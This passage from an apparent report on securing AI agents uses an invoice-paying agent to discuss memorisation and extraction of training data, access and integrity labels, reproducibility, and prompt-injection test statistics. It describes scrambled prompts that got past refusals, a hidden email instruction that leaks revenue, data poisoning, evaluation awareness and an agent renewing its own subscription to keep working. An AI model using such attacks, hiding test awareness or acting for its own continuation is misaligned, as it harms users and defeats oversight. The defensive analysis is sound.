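The case for the highest-label rule rests on models keeping recognisable parts of their training data, and experiments with books show that they can keep a great deal. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, gave four commercial models the opening words of a book and repeatedly asked them to continue. In one run, Claude 3.7 Sonnet reproduced 95.8% of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* almost word for word, after the researchers had tried 258 scrambled versions of their first request to get past its refusals. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 produced 76.8% and 70.3% without scrambled requests. GPT-4.1 refused to continue after the first chapter, about 4% of the book. Most attempts on the eleven copyrighted books studied recovered 10% or less.

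A model that refuses to repeat a text may still contain it. In *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-4o to write passages from plot summaries of 81 books, and it never reproduced more than 26 consecutive words. They then fine-tuned models to expand summaries of Haruki Murakami's novels into the full text. Given summaries of books by other authors, these models produced verbatim passages of more than 460 words. Fine-tuning on machine-written stories had little effect. This suggests that the Murakami training made it possible to extract text the models had already memorised.

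That study's figure of up to 85–90% of a book needs some care because it counts every match of at least five words, pooled over 100 attempts at each passage. In the tests on other authors' books, about three-quarters of the matching text came in runs of only five to nine words. But chance can't explain the longer runs, and those of 50 words or more covered 69% of *Coraline*.

Popular books are an extreme case, because training data may contain many copies of them and models memorise repeated text more readily. Hospital records are closer to what an organisation would want to protect. In *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, Szep, Marin Ruiz and colleagues (2026) trained models on 26,306 German discharge summaries to write follow-up plans, a task that never required producing anyone's name. They then gave the models the text that came just before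 a name in the records and let the models continue.

A Llama model with 3 billion parameters gave the exact name six times, no more often than before the training. When the researchers counted any name that occurred in the records, the total rose from 945 before the training to 4,803 after it. The 945 must have been lucky guesses, since the model had not yet seen these private records, and part of the rise may come from learning which names are common in German hospitals. In models with 8 to 12 billion parameters, fine-tuning did not consistently increase leakage. But a name's frequency in the records explained less than a quarter of the variation in its frequency in the output, so a company can't assume that a rarely mentioned secret is safe.

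Later training can also revive information that a model seems to have forgotten. *Sleeping Secrets* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied small models that had learned email addresses from the archive of Enron, the bankrupt energy company, and then lost some of them through training on unrelated text. Each model guessed addresses and was fine-tuned on the guesses it rated most probable. Although the models were given no real addresses to learn from, their recall of 100 target addresses rose by 6 to 21 percentage points. In a comparison of two matched models, the same fine-tuning raised recall from 42% to 63% in the one that had previously seen the targets, but did not raise it in the one that had not.

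Companies often fine-tune a model by training a small set of extra weights, called an adapter, and leaving the original weights unchanged. This can still reveal which records were in the training data. *Provably Protecting Fine-Tuned LLMs from Training Data Extraction while Preserving Utility* (2026) cites an attack on adapters that, given one record from the training data and one from outside it, would correctly identify the training record about 77% of the time.

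Nobody can predict which secrets a model will reveal, or in reply to which question, so the highest classification label is the right default. This does not mean that any user can get any secret out of any model.

### Can a shared model still be useful?

Applying the rule strictly can leave a model with hardly any users. German (2026), in *These startups are racing to make AI safe*, quotes Brian Raymond, a former CIA analyst who now runs a data company, on how intelligence agencies separate their secrets. An analyst who works on Iraq should not read reports from covert sources about Chinese military technology. A model trained on both subjects could answer questions about both, so only someone cleared for both could use it.

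The problem may soon arise in practice. The US Defense Department has discussed letting AI companies train models on classified data in accredited data centres, according to The Decoder's *Pentagon plans to let AI companies train models on classified data*. Accreditation would protect the data during training but would not determine who may query the finished model.

An organisation could train several models, each on documents that all of that model's users may read. Bhatt and colleagues treat this as choosing a set of people and a set of documents so that every person may read every document. Adding documents usually reduces the number of people who may read them all, as in this hypothetical company with 1,000 staff.

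| Training documents | Number of documents | Staff who may read all of them | Permitted pairs of person and document |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handbooks and templates | 2,000 | 1,000 | 2,000,000 |
| The same, plus finance files | 5,000 | 50 | 250,000 |
| The same, plus personnel files and board papers | 6,000 | 2 | 12,000 |

If the administrator has no preference, Bhatt and colleagues look for the choice with the most permitted pairs. An exact search is too slow for a large organisation, so Microsoft, where they work, uses an approximate method in its Copilot Tuning product. Here the method would pick the handbook model, the least useful one for the finance team. The administrator can avoid this by naming the users first and letting the software select every document that all of them may read. Permissions also change after training, so when someone leaves the finance team, the company has to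 withdraw that person's access to the model as well as to the files.

Retrieval keeps secrets out of the model's weights. German describes systems in which a general-purpose model answers the Iraq analyst's questions using a library of only the documents she is allowed to read. The China reports are in neither the library nor the model. Bhatt and colleagues argue that fine-tuning teaches a model a specialist field more effectively, so retrieval can give somewhat worse answers, but document permissions are far easier to change than weights.

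Checking only the user's permissions is not enough when somebody else will see the answer. Bhatt and colleagues demonstrate this with an email assistant. Bob, an outsider, writes to Alice to suggest a meeting and hides an instruction in the message to look up a project's revenue in millions and propose that day of the month. The assistant finds $7 million, a figure Alice is allowed to see, and drafts a reply proposing 7 May. Alice sees nothing odd and sends it, which reveals the revenue to Bob. To prevent this, the system would have to retrieve only documents that every recipient is allowed to read, or ask Alice before using anything else.

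Differential privacy takes a mathematical approach, limiting how much any one record can influence the trained model. During training, the software caps the adjustment that each example can cause and adds random noise. Let A be the model trained with a particular record and B the model trained without it. For every set S of possible results:

P(A is in S) ≤ e^ε × P(B is in S) + δ

The same holds with A and B exchanged. A smaller ε gives stronger protection, and δ is a tiny allowance for exceptions. Szep and colleagues used values of ε from 2 to 8. Ignoring δ, a single record could make a result at most about 7 times as likely when ε is 2 and about 3,000 times as likely when ε is 8. These are worst-case limits, and real leakage is usually much smaller. In the hospital experiment, differential privacy reduced the count of any names from the records by more than 60%, the best result of the methods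 tested. However, training was unstable and results varied between runs.

The limit covers one record, but a company secret is usually spread over many. Plans for an acquisition might appear in dozens of emails and drafts. For ten related records, ε is ten times larger, so a reasonable value of 2 becomes 20 and the factor of 7 becomes about 485 million. Bhatt and colleagues conclude that adding enough noise to protect such groups would make the model useless.

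Unlearning tries to remove particular information after training, usually by further training the model not to produce it. Szep and colleagues found that this method, and a related one that rewards a model for withholding personal data, generally balanced privacy and usefulness more consistently than differential privacy. The attack in *Sleeping Secrets* became much weaker after explicit unlearning. However, Li, Chen and colleagues cite earlier work in which fine-tuning restored information that a model had supposedly unlearned. Somebody must also specify what the model should forget, and a failed attempt to extract a secret doesn't prove that the model no longer contains it. Unlearning is a reasonable repair after a mistake, but it doesn't justify lowering a model's label.

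For most organisations, it is sensible to keep secrets in a retrieval store and fine-tune a model only on documents that all its users may read. If some of those permissions are wrong, differential privacy and unlearning can reduce the damage.

### A second label for trustworthiness

The invoice agent's sources also need an integrity label, because how secret something is reveals little about how far to trust it.

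| Source | Secrecy | Integrity |
|---|---|---|
| Anonymous web page | Public | Low |
| Supplier's invoice | Confidential | Low |
| The company's published payment terms | Public | High |
| Vendor database | Confidential | High |

If a model counts as a program that reads its training data, Biba's strict ban on reading less trustworthy data extends to training. The model then takes the highest secrecy level and the lowest integrity level found among its sources. The model trained on web pages, manuals and acquisition plans would be Secret, but no more trustworthy than the web pages. Averaging the integrity levels would be a mistake, since 250 documents can be enough to plant a backdoor.

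The rule is practical for small collections. The company can let only named employees change the fine-tuning examples, vendor records and tool descriptions. It can also stop the agent from saving email content to its persistent memory until somebody has checked it. NIST's (2026) draft outline of controls for predictive AI lists a similar measure, which restricts inputs to trusted sources and approved formats.

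Pretraining data is far too large for people to classify document by document. At one minute each, a reviewer would need about 2,400 years of full-time work to check even the 260 million or so documents used to train the largest model in the 250-document experiment. Labelling whole websites would be quicker, but strangers can publish under a trusted site's name by posting in its comment section or taking over its expired domain.

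A developer who applied the strict rule would have to leave most of the web out of the training data and end up with a much weaker model. Biba's low-water mark policy would allow training on that data but give every large model the lowest label, so the label would no longer distinguish a careful developer from a careless one. Companies can still act on the low label by treating any general-purpose model as untrusted and having ordinary software check each account number against the vendor database before any payment is made.

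### When permitted records add up to a secret

An answer that combines several records can reveal too much even if every record is correctly labelled. Suppose an accounts clerk may see each department's monthly payroll total and the list of new employees, but not individual salaries. The legal department's payroll was €42,000 in March and €47,500 in April. One lawyer joined on 1 April, and nobody else's pay changed. If the clerk asks why legal costs rose, an agent could correctly answer that the new lawyer earns €5,500 a month.

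This is the aggregation problem. Giving the answer the highest label among its sources doesn't solve it, because both sources are Internal and the answer is Confidential. A clerk could always have worked out the salary by subtraction, but only by thinking to try it. An agent may search a dozen systems to answer a routine question and reveal the salary even though nobody was looking for it.

In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a NIST concept paper from February, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) ask the public how an organisation should determine the sensitivity of data that an agent has combined, and whether the user may see the result. They raise the case of an agent that gains access to new tools and resources, but do not offer an answer.

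Giving the agent only the sources it needs for each task is more dependable than the obvious alternatives, although it can then no longer answer some questions. A company could label dangerous combinations of datasets in advance, but 200 datasets make 19,900 pairs and more than 1.3 million groups of three. It could block totals that cover only one or two people, but both payroll totals here cover a whole department. Tracking what each user has already learned fails when two colleagues each ask for half the information.

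### What can provenance records and signatures prove?

An integrity label is only as reliable as the provenance records that show where the data came from. Booth and colleagues propose tracking the sources of an agent's prompts and data, so that an organisation can consider those sources when deciding what the agent may do.

A model's record begins when someone collects the training data. The collector notes the source and date of each file and computes its hash, a short fingerprint that changes if the file does. Each later step, such as filtering or removing duplicates, adds the hashes of its input and output and the software version. The training run adds its settings and the hash of the finished weights. An investigator can then trace the model back to the original files.

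Such a record can't show that a web page was accurate or harmless when somebody downloaded it, and it is reliable only if its entries are honest. The most direct check would be to repeat the training, but that would take as much computing as the first run, and small numerical differences between computers could still produce different weights.

An AI bill of materials lists everything that went into a system. The supplier records the base model, datasets, adapters and software libraries, with their versions and origins, and updates the list with each release. The customer compares the list with reports of known problems. If a dataset is later found to be poisoned, the customer can quickly find every system that used it. But a supplier may write only "publicly available text" under training data, and the customer has no reliable way to work out the missing entries from the model's weights.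 Even a complete list does not show how each dataset affected the model's behaviour.

Model signing protects the files on their way from the publisher to the customer:

1. The publisher computes a hash of every file in the model, including the settings files, and puts the hashes in a list.
2. The publisher signs the list with a private key, a secret number that only the publisher should have.
3. The customer checks the signature with the matching public key.
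4. The customer computes the hashes of the downloaded files and compares them with the list.

If both checks succeed, the files are exactly those the key holder signed. The checks would detect an altered copy that an attacker had substituted for the model on a download site. They would not detect a backdoor that came from the training data, because the publisher would have signed the poisoned weights in the same way as clean ones. Someone who steals the key can also produce valid signatures, and a customer who uses a model over the internet has no files to check.

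### Labels that Copilot ignored

Correct labels still need software that enforces them. Microsoft 365 Copilot is an AI assistant that can search a user's emails and documents, and companies can set a rule that stops it from using anything labelled Confidential. In early 2026, Copilot Chat summarised some emails that this rule should have blocked. Microsoft blamed a code fault that let Copilot pick up labelled messages in the Sent Items and Drafts folders, according to Office365ITPros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026).

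Customers first reported the problem on 21 January, and Microsoft was distributing a fix by 10 February. TechInformed found that public copies of Microsoft's notices did not disclose when the fault began, how many organisations it affected or how many emails Copilot had processed.

According to ITPro's *Microsoft Copilot bug saw AI snoop on confidential emails*, Microsoft said the fault gave nobody access to information they were not already authorised to see. This is plausible, since the messages were in the users' own folders. But the rule was meant to restrict the program, much as Bell–LaPadula restricts software more tightly than the person running it. An employee may be allowed to read a confidential draft, yet the company may not want its contents in an AI summary that the employee could paste into an unlabelled document.

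After the fix, Office365ITPros tested the rule with a labelled email about an invented "Project Bunny". Copilot replied that it had found a reference to the project but could not disclose the content because of the label. The site noted that the sent messages folder is an obvious place to test, since confidential emails routinely end up there. Any company that relies on these labels can place a harmless labelled message in every folder, ask the assistant about it, and repeat the test after each update.

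## Why do model outputs vary, and what can a security test show?

A language model's results on a security test can change from one run to the next even when the software hasn't changed, so repeating the test only after each update may not be enough. Some of this variation is deliberate, and some is a side effect of how providers run models quickly and cheaply. Whoever approves an invoice agent needs to know how much of the variation engineers can remove and what a test can show about the rest.

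### Sampling and temperature

For each step of its output, a model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. Software turns the scores into probabilities and draws one token at random, which is called sampling. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favours high scores. If token i has the score zᵢ and the temperature is T, its probability is:

pᵢ = e^(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ e^(zⱼ/T)

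The sum runs over all the tokens. Suppose the invoice agent is reading a doubtful invoice. At a temperature of 1, the model gives "hold" a probability of 90% and "pay" 10%. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 cuts the probability of "pay" to about 1%, and raising the temperature to 2 increases that probability to 25%. At a temperature of zero, the software skips the random draw and takes the token with the highest score, so in theory the agent holds this invoice every time.

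Tests can be repeatable despite random sampling. Computers produce "random" numbers with a formula that starts from a number called the seed, and the same seed always produces the same numbers. But *The Token Not Taken* (2026) points out that a seed controls only the sampling. The scores can also differ from run to run, and making them repeatable requires changes to the software that computes them.

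### Why temperature zero is not enough

Computers store a model's numbers in floating point, a format with a limited number of digits, and round the result of each addition. The order of the additions can therefore change the total. With three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 rounds to 1,000, and so does adding another 4. Adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Thinking Machines Lab, September 2025), Horace He and colleagues added the same eight numbers in 10,000 random orders and got 102 different totals.

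A model's ordinary calculations rarely contain a step whose order depends on which core of the graphics processor (GPU) finishes first. When Horace He and colleagues repeated one large matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a GPU, the result was identical every time. They found that the unpredictable finishing order of parallel cores, which engineers often blame for variable outputs, is not the main cause.

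The main cause is batching, in which a server processes several customers' requests together. Its software divides up the sums differently for different batch sizes because this is faster, and the batch size depends on how busy the server is. Other customers' traffic can therefore change the last digits of the invoice agent's scores, even though no information passes between the requests.

To measure the effect, the researchers asked Qwen3-235B, an open model, to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. They got 80 different answers, and the most common one appeared only 78 times. The answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave the physicist's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City".

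These tiny rounding differences matter mainly when no token is clearly the most likely. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) compared token probabilities across several GPUs, models and batch sizes. The variation was negligible for probabilities close to 0 or 1 but significant for those between 0.2 and 0.8. An invoice agent's decisions would therefore vary most between runs on borderline invoices, where it is also most likely to be wrong.

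A single changed token can also alter everything after it, because the model builds on its own earlier text. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that this is especially noticeable in reasoning models, which write out long workings before they answer. A rounding difference near the start can lead to a different line of reasoning and a less accurate result. Changing the number or type of GPUs can have the same effect as changing the batch size. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026), a critique of deterministic inference, cites studies in which accuracy on the same tasks varied by double-digit percentages between runs at temperature zero. A supplier who ran such a test several times and published the best score would overstate the model's accuracy.

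He and colleagues fixed the problem by rewriting three of the model's operations so that they add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. All 1,000 answers about Feynman were then identical. In a test with a smaller model, the change increased the time for 1,000 requests from 26 seconds to 42, or by about 62%. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how the developers of SGLang, a program for running models, built on this work and reduced the average slowdown to about 34%. Their version also accepts a seed for each request, so runs above temperature zero are repeatable too.

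A company can use these methods today on an open model it runs on its own servers, but it depends on the provider for a model it reaches over the internet. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) describes a test in which researchers sent OpenAI's service thousands of requests with fixed seeds. The outputs still diverged, though only at a small number of token positions.

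### Changes behind the same name

Providers can also change a model, its default settings or the software around it without the customer doing anything. Professional testers can miss such changes. Gray Swan, a security company that tests models for Anthropic, ran some Claude 5 models in what it believed was a mode without "thinking", the extra reasoning before an answer. But the default in Anthropic's service had changed, so thinking was on whenever a request did not mention it. Anthropic corrected the results in its September 2026 system card (a developer's description of a model and its tests) for Claude Fable 5.1.

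Outputs sometimes vary because a different model answers. Anthropic's service screens requests to its Fable models and passes some of those it flags to an older model. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, a June 2026 article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that outside testers of Claude Fable 5 could not readily tell which model was answering. In one of the September coding tests, the older Claude Opus 4.8 produced 95% of the valid responses to requests for Fable 5.1.

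Using a model with published weights does not entirely avoid the problem. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* notes that the same weights have performed differently at different hosting companies. Likely reasons include quantization, which stores the weights with fewer digits to save memory, and differences in how companies format the conversation for the model.

Customers can request a fixed model version where the provider offers one, and rerun the same tests regularly. Small changes will still be hard to notice. If an agent's failure rate doubled from 1% to 2%, the average number of failures in 300 tests would rise from three to six, and chance alone often produces a difference that large.

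### Repeatable does not mean predictable

People often use "nondeterminism" for three different problems. Strictly, it means that the same input produces different outputs on different runs. People also use it for sensitivity, where a small change to the input produces a very different output, and for unpredictability, where the people responsible for a system cannot work out beforehand what it will do.

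A deterministic system can still be sensitive to small changes in its input and hard to predict. For example, the same file always produces the same hash, but changing one letter changes the hash completely, and nobody can predict the new hash without computing it.

| Problem | Example with the invoice agent | Does deterministic inference remove it? |
|---|---|---|
| Nondeterminism | The agent holds a forged invoice on Monday and pays an identical one on Tuesday | Yes, if the model, settings, hardware and context are all the same |
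| Sensitivity | The agent holds the forgery, but pays it when the forger writes "Ltd" instead of "Limited" | No |
| Unpredictability | The agent renews a subscription to keep working, which nobody expected | No |

Unpredictability is the hardest of these to deal with. Li and colleagues argue that when a model drives a program's logic, it is harder to work out which states the program can reach, list the undesirable things it might do, or prove that it is safe. Running the same calculation in the same order every time does not make the calculation easier to understand.

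Deterministic inference still lets an investigator who has the complete context of a bad payment replay the decision, and it lets an engineer confirm that a fix works on the input that caused the error. In daily use, though, the context rarely repeats exactly, because the date, the inbox and the vendor records keep changing.

Deterministic inference can also both hinder and help attackers. When outputs vary, an attacker can send the same malicious invoice ten times and hope that one gets through. If inference were deterministic, resending the invoice in an identical context would be pointless, but the attacker could change a word and try again. A message that worked would also work every time the agent saw it in the same context.

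### What 300 clean tests rule out

If an agent mishandles a proportion p of invoices, the chance that it handles n randomly chosen ones correctly is (1 − p)^n. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean result, testers set this chance to 5% and solve for p:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

If an agent passes every test, dividing 3 by the number of tests gives the approximate 95% upper bound on its failure rate. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. After 300 tests without a failure, the bound is 1%. The agent's true failure rate may well be much lower, but an agent that failed 1% of the time would still pass all 300 tests about once in twenty tries.

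| Clean tests | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Failures this allows in 10,000 invoices a month |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | about 10% | 1,000 |
| 300 | 1% | 100 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1 |

A company that wants to limit the agent to one mistake a month therefore needs about 30,000 tests without a failure. Software can run that many, but it also has to judge every result correctly. A checker that misses some bad payments would make the agent look more reliable than it is. A single failure in 300 tests raises the upper bound on the failure rate to about 1.6%.

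The formula works only if the test invoices are a random sample of what the agent will face. Running one easy invoice 300 times shows only how the agent handles that invoice, and with deterministic inference, 300 identical runs provide no more information than one. Last year's invoices are a better sample, but they may not include a new supplier's format and almost certainly don't contain a backdoor trigger. Most importantly, a random sample of honest invoices doesn't represent what a criminal will send.

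### An attacker who can try again

If each attack succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is:

1 − (1 − p)^k

At a success rate of 2%, an attacker who can make 50 attempts succeeds about 64% of the time.

| Success rate per attempt | 10 attempts | 50 attempts | 200 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 5% | 18% |
| 1% | 10% | 39% | 87% |
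| 2% | 18% | 64% | 98% |

The middle row shows the highest success rate consistent with 300 attack tests in which every attack failed. At that rate, an attacker who makes 50 attempts has up to a 39% chance of succeeding at least once, even though the risk from a single attempt sounds low.

An attacker can spread the attempts across many companies. Anthropic describes an attacker who sends the same email to a thousand inboxes without choosing a target. At a success rate of 0.1%, the mailing would hijack one agent on average, and no company would have received more than one suspicious message.

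### The US agent-hijacking tests

In *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* (January 2025), NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) reports some of the clearest evidence on both repeated and improved attacks. CAISI uses "agent hijacking" to mean prompt injection against an agent.

Its staff used AgentDojo, a free test suite from the Swiss university ETH Zurich. AgentDojo simulates an office workspace, a travel service, the messaging app Slack and a bank. In each test, the agent receives an ordinary task from a user and comes across data containing an instruction to do something harmful. The attack succeeds if the agent completes the harmful task. The agent ran on the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one of the models that had best resisted AgentDojo's standard attacks.

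The strongest of the standard attacks succeeded 11% of the time. CAISI then worked with testers from the UK AI Security Institute to design new attacks for this model. They developed the attacks on some of the workspace tasks and tested them on others, so they could not tailor the attacks to the tasks used for testing. The best new attack succeeded 81% of the time. The new attacks also worked in the other three settings, which suggests that a real attacker may not need to know much about the company.

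In another experiment, CAISI repeated attacks for five harmful tasks 25 times each. The average success rate was 57% for a single attempt and 80% after 25, but rates differed widely between tasks. Getting the agent to download and run a malicious program worked often and would let an attacker do almost anything on the user's computer. Stealing and deleting files and then sending a ransom demand worked much less often, but would be far more serious than sending a harmless email, another of the tasks. A company should therefore look at the success rate for each kind of harm as well as the average.

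The tested model is now two years old, and newer ones resist attacks far better. The jump from 11% to 81% still matters because both tests used the same model and only the attackers' effort changed.

In a later, much larger public competition, more than 400 participants made over 250,000 attempts on 13 leading models and found at least one successful attack on each, according to CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*. This alone is weak evidence about any of the models, because at an average of about 19,000 attempts per model, even one that failed once in 5,000 attempts would almost certainly have failed at least once. The more useful findings are that the number of successful attacks differed sharply between models, and that attacks that beat the more resistant models often worked on the weaker ones, but not the other way round.

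### Success rates by number of attempts

Some developers and testers now report how the risk grows with repeated attempts. Anthropic's July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 gives results from a Gray Swan benchmark built from attacks that had worked in public competitions. Attacks on Opus 5 succeeded 0.2% of the time with a single attempt and 2.0% within 15 attempts. For OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the rates were 3.1% and 20.0%. In the September edition of the benchmark, the rates for Fable 5.1 were 0.1% and 1.0%.

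Earlier results covered more attempts. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports attack success rates of 4.7% for one attempt, 33.6% for ten and 63% for a hundred. For Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, the technology news site VentureBeat reports that attacks through a graphical interface succeeded 17.8% of the time on the first attempt and 78.6% of the time within 200 attempts. In a restricted coding environment, none of the 200 attempts succeeded, a difference that a single figure for the model would have hidden.

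Comparing these results with the formula shows how far real attempts are from independent.

| Test | One attempt | Number of attempts | Formula's prediction | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 15 | 38% | 20.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, graphical interface | 17.8% | 200 | over 99.9% | 78.6% |
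| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, CAISI's five tasks | 57% | 25 | over 99.9% | 80% |

The formula overestimates the attack's chance of success in every case, probably because the single-attempt figure is an average over easy and hard targets. Suppose an attack never works on half of an agent's tasks and works on 4% of attempts against the other half. The average success rate is 2%, so the formula predicts a 64% chance of success after 50 attempts. The true average is about 44%, because retrying doesn't help on the immune half. On the vulnerable half the chance is 87%, and an attacker who finds out which tasks are vulnerable will concentrate on them.

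The formula can also underestimate an attacker's success. It uses the same chance of success for every attempt, but a person who sees how the agent responds can improve the attack each time. Measuring success at 1, 10 and 100 attempts is therefore much better than calculating the later figures from the first.

### How much the attacker matters

Anthropic's September system card reports an even larger jump in attack success rate than CAISI's. Gray Swan's automated attacker, Shade, learns from its earlier attempts and had 200 attempts at each of 40 coding scenarios. The existing version succeeded in 2.68% of its attempts on Claude Opus 5 with thinking switched on. A new version, which Gray Swan had trained for longer and on more varied attacks, succeeded in 90.93%.

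Anthropic warns that this test gives the attacker unusual advantages. Gray Swan had trained Shade on the same 40 scenarios, while a real criminal usually doesn't know how the target has set up its agent, and repeated attempts make detection more likely. This is a good reason not to treat 91% as a forecast. But it doesn't make 2.68% a reliable measure of security, because the older version had also trained on those scenarios. A low success rate may only mean that nobody has yet built a good enough attack.

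The same test shows that a safeguard's measured effect depends on what testers count. Anthropic's extra safeguard, which inspects tool results before the model acts on them, reduced the new attacker's success from 90.93% of attempts to 18.21%, but at least one attempt still succeeded in each of the 40 scenarios. If a company can spot and block an attacker after a few failures, the share of attempts that succeed is the better measure. The share of scenarios with at least one success is more useful when nobody is watching and one diverted payment is enough to cause serious harm.

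Results for one model can also change between reports even when the attacker stays the same. In July, Anthropic reported that Shade had succeeded in 0.56% of attempts on Opus 5, breaking 13 of the 40 scenarios. In September, the older version of Shade succeeded in 2.68% of attempts and broke 27 scenarios. The results probably changed because the September tests included requests that the service had passed to Opus 4.8, which produced 57% of the valid responses and had been much easier to attack in July. The September figures are the relevant ones for customers who use that service.

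### Behaviour under test

Every calculation so far assumes that the agent behaves the same way in a test as in real use. Models can sometimes recognise a test from clues such as obviously invented company names or an overly neat situation. Anthropic examined the internal workings of Mythos 5.1, the same underlying model as Fable 5.1, and found signs that the model recognised some evaluations without mentioning this in its output. Anthropic found little sign of sandbagging, which means deliberately performing below one's ability.

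This does not show that the model behaved better because it recognised the test. But if it did, more test runs would not reveal it, because a thousand clean results from an artificial inbox could all be too favourable for the same reason. Testers can reduce this risk by using copies of real correspondence and working versions of the company's own tools, with payments going to a dummy bank. They can also compare the test results with samples of what the agent does after release.

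### What a test report should contain

To interpret a success rate, a reader needs to know what the testers ran and how hard they tried. The table gives these details for a hypothetical test of the invoice agent.

| Item | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Model version | Exact version and test dates; another model answered 4% of requests |
| Settings | Temperature 0.7, thinking on, the company's own system instructions, all payment tools connected, injection filter on |
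| Number of runs | 60 scenarios with 50 attempts each, 3,000 in total |
| Attempts allowed | Results after 1, 10 and 50 attempts |
| Attacker effort | Two experienced testers for five days, who saw the agent's replies and revised their attacks |
| Result per attempt | 90 of 3,000 attempts succeeded (3%) |
| Result per scenario | At least one attack succeeded in 12 of 60 scenarios (20%; 95% confidence interval 12% to 32%) |
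| Type of harm | Payment to a false account in 3 scenarios, disclosure of contract terms in 9 |

A confidence interval gives the range of true rates that fit the result reasonably well. Here the company has to calculate it from the 60 scenarios, because the 50 attempts on the same scenario tend to succeed or fail together. Treating all 3,000 attempts as independent would give an interval of about 2.4% to 3.6% for the rate per attempt, which is far too narrow. To get a more precise estimate, the company needs more scenarios rather than more attempts at the same ones.

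Intervals also keep buyers from reading too much into small differences. In Anthropic's September tests of agents that operate a computer through its screen, two of 2,800 attacks succeeded against Fable 5.1 (0.07%) and five of 2,800 against Opus 5 (0.18%). Anthropic rightly calls the difference indistinguishable from noise, even though the second rate is more than twice the first.

The entry for attacker effort is the easiest to leave out and often the most informative. A result of "no successful attacks" means little if testers spent an afternoon trying a published list of old attacks, as the CAISI results show. It would be good evidence if they had spent a week adapting their attacks to this agent, though only for the version and settings they tested. Whoever decides whether the remaining failure rate is acceptable needs to know which kind of test produced it.

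## Who is acting when an AI agent acts?

Even a well-tested invoice agent will sometimes pay the wrong account. When a payment goes wrong, the company has to find out whether the agent, an employee or a thief with a stolen credential sent it, and on whose authority. Its chances of finding out depend largely on how administrators connected the agent to the payment system.

### Four questions about one payment

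Suppose Ana, an accounts clerk, asks the agent to deal with invoice 1187. At 10:02 the payment service receives a request to send €4,200 to the supplier. The request raises four questions.

| | Question | Answer for the invoice agent |
|---|---|---|
| Identification | Which principal does the request name? | The invoice agent, working for Ana |
| Authentication | What proves it? | A credential that only the running agent should be able to obtain |
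| Authorisation | May this principal do this? | Ana may pay suppliers, and she gave the agent this invoice |
| Accountability | Who answers for the result? | The agent's owner in the finance department, with a log that links Ana, the agent and the payment |

When an employee logs in and makes a payment, the login largely answers all four questions. With an agent, answering one question may not answer the others. A thief who has copied the agent's credential passes authentication without being the agent. An agent that follows a hidden instruction in an email passes authentication legitimately, but the payment is not the one Ana asked for.

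Accountability for an AI agent's actions must extend beyond the agent itself. Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *AI Identity*, point out that an agent has no legal personhood and derives its identity from a human or an organisation. OpenAI likewise holds whoever deployed the agent responsible for the outcome.

### Three ways to connect the agent

The quickest method is to give the agent Ana's password or run it in her computer account, because the agent can then immediately do everything Ana can do, with no setup. NIST's *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 article on agent identity, describes this as a common pattern.

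The company could instead use a service account, which belongs to software rather than a person. Suppose it already has one called finance-automation, which three other programs use. The third option is to give the agent its own account and have Ana delegate limited authority to it for each job. Service accounts and agents' own accounts are both non-human identities, meaning accounts or credentials that software uses.

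| Design | Entry in the payment log | What an investigator still cannot tell |
|---|---|---|
| Ana's login | 10:02, ana, paid €4,200 | Whether Ana or the agent made the payment |
| Shared service account | 10:02, finance-automation, paid €4,200 | Which of four programs made it, and who asked |
| Own identity with delegation | 10:02, invoice-agent for ana, invoice 1187, paid €4,200 | Why the agent chose that bank account |

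If the agent uses Ana's login, she could truthfully deny making a payment but be unable to prove it. She could also make a dishonest payment and blame the agent. Security staff use the term non-repudiation for evidence strong enough to prevent false denials. NIST warns that borrowed logins undermine it, which matters most for financial transactions and health records.

The designs also differ in what the company can switch off. Disabling Ana's login stops the agent but also stops Ana from working. Changing the shared account's password interrupts three unrelated programs. If the agent has its own identity, the company can cut it off alone, or withdraw only the authority that Ana gave it.

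If an email led the agent to change the account number, even the best of these log entries would show only that the agent was acting for Ana. The entry would be accurate, but it would omit the stranger's influence on the payment. To find that out, an investigator needs a record of what the agent read. OpenAI recommends logging the person who started the work, the agent, the task, the relevant context, the action and its destination, any approvals and the actual effect, while removing sensitive content where possible. The agent must not be able to edit this record.

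The agent does much of its work without a user. It may process the overnight email before anyone arrives, and recording Ana as the user for the resulting payments would be false. The log should instead record that the agent acted for the finance department, under a standing authority that a named manager approved.

### How Ana's authority reaches the payment service

OAuth 2.0 is a widely used standard that lets a program use a service on someone's behalf without knowing that person's password. The program presents a token, a small signed file that works like a pass. An extension from 2020 called token exchange (RFC 8693) lets a program swap one token for another that names both the user and the program acting for that user. For invoice 1187, the exchange could work like this:

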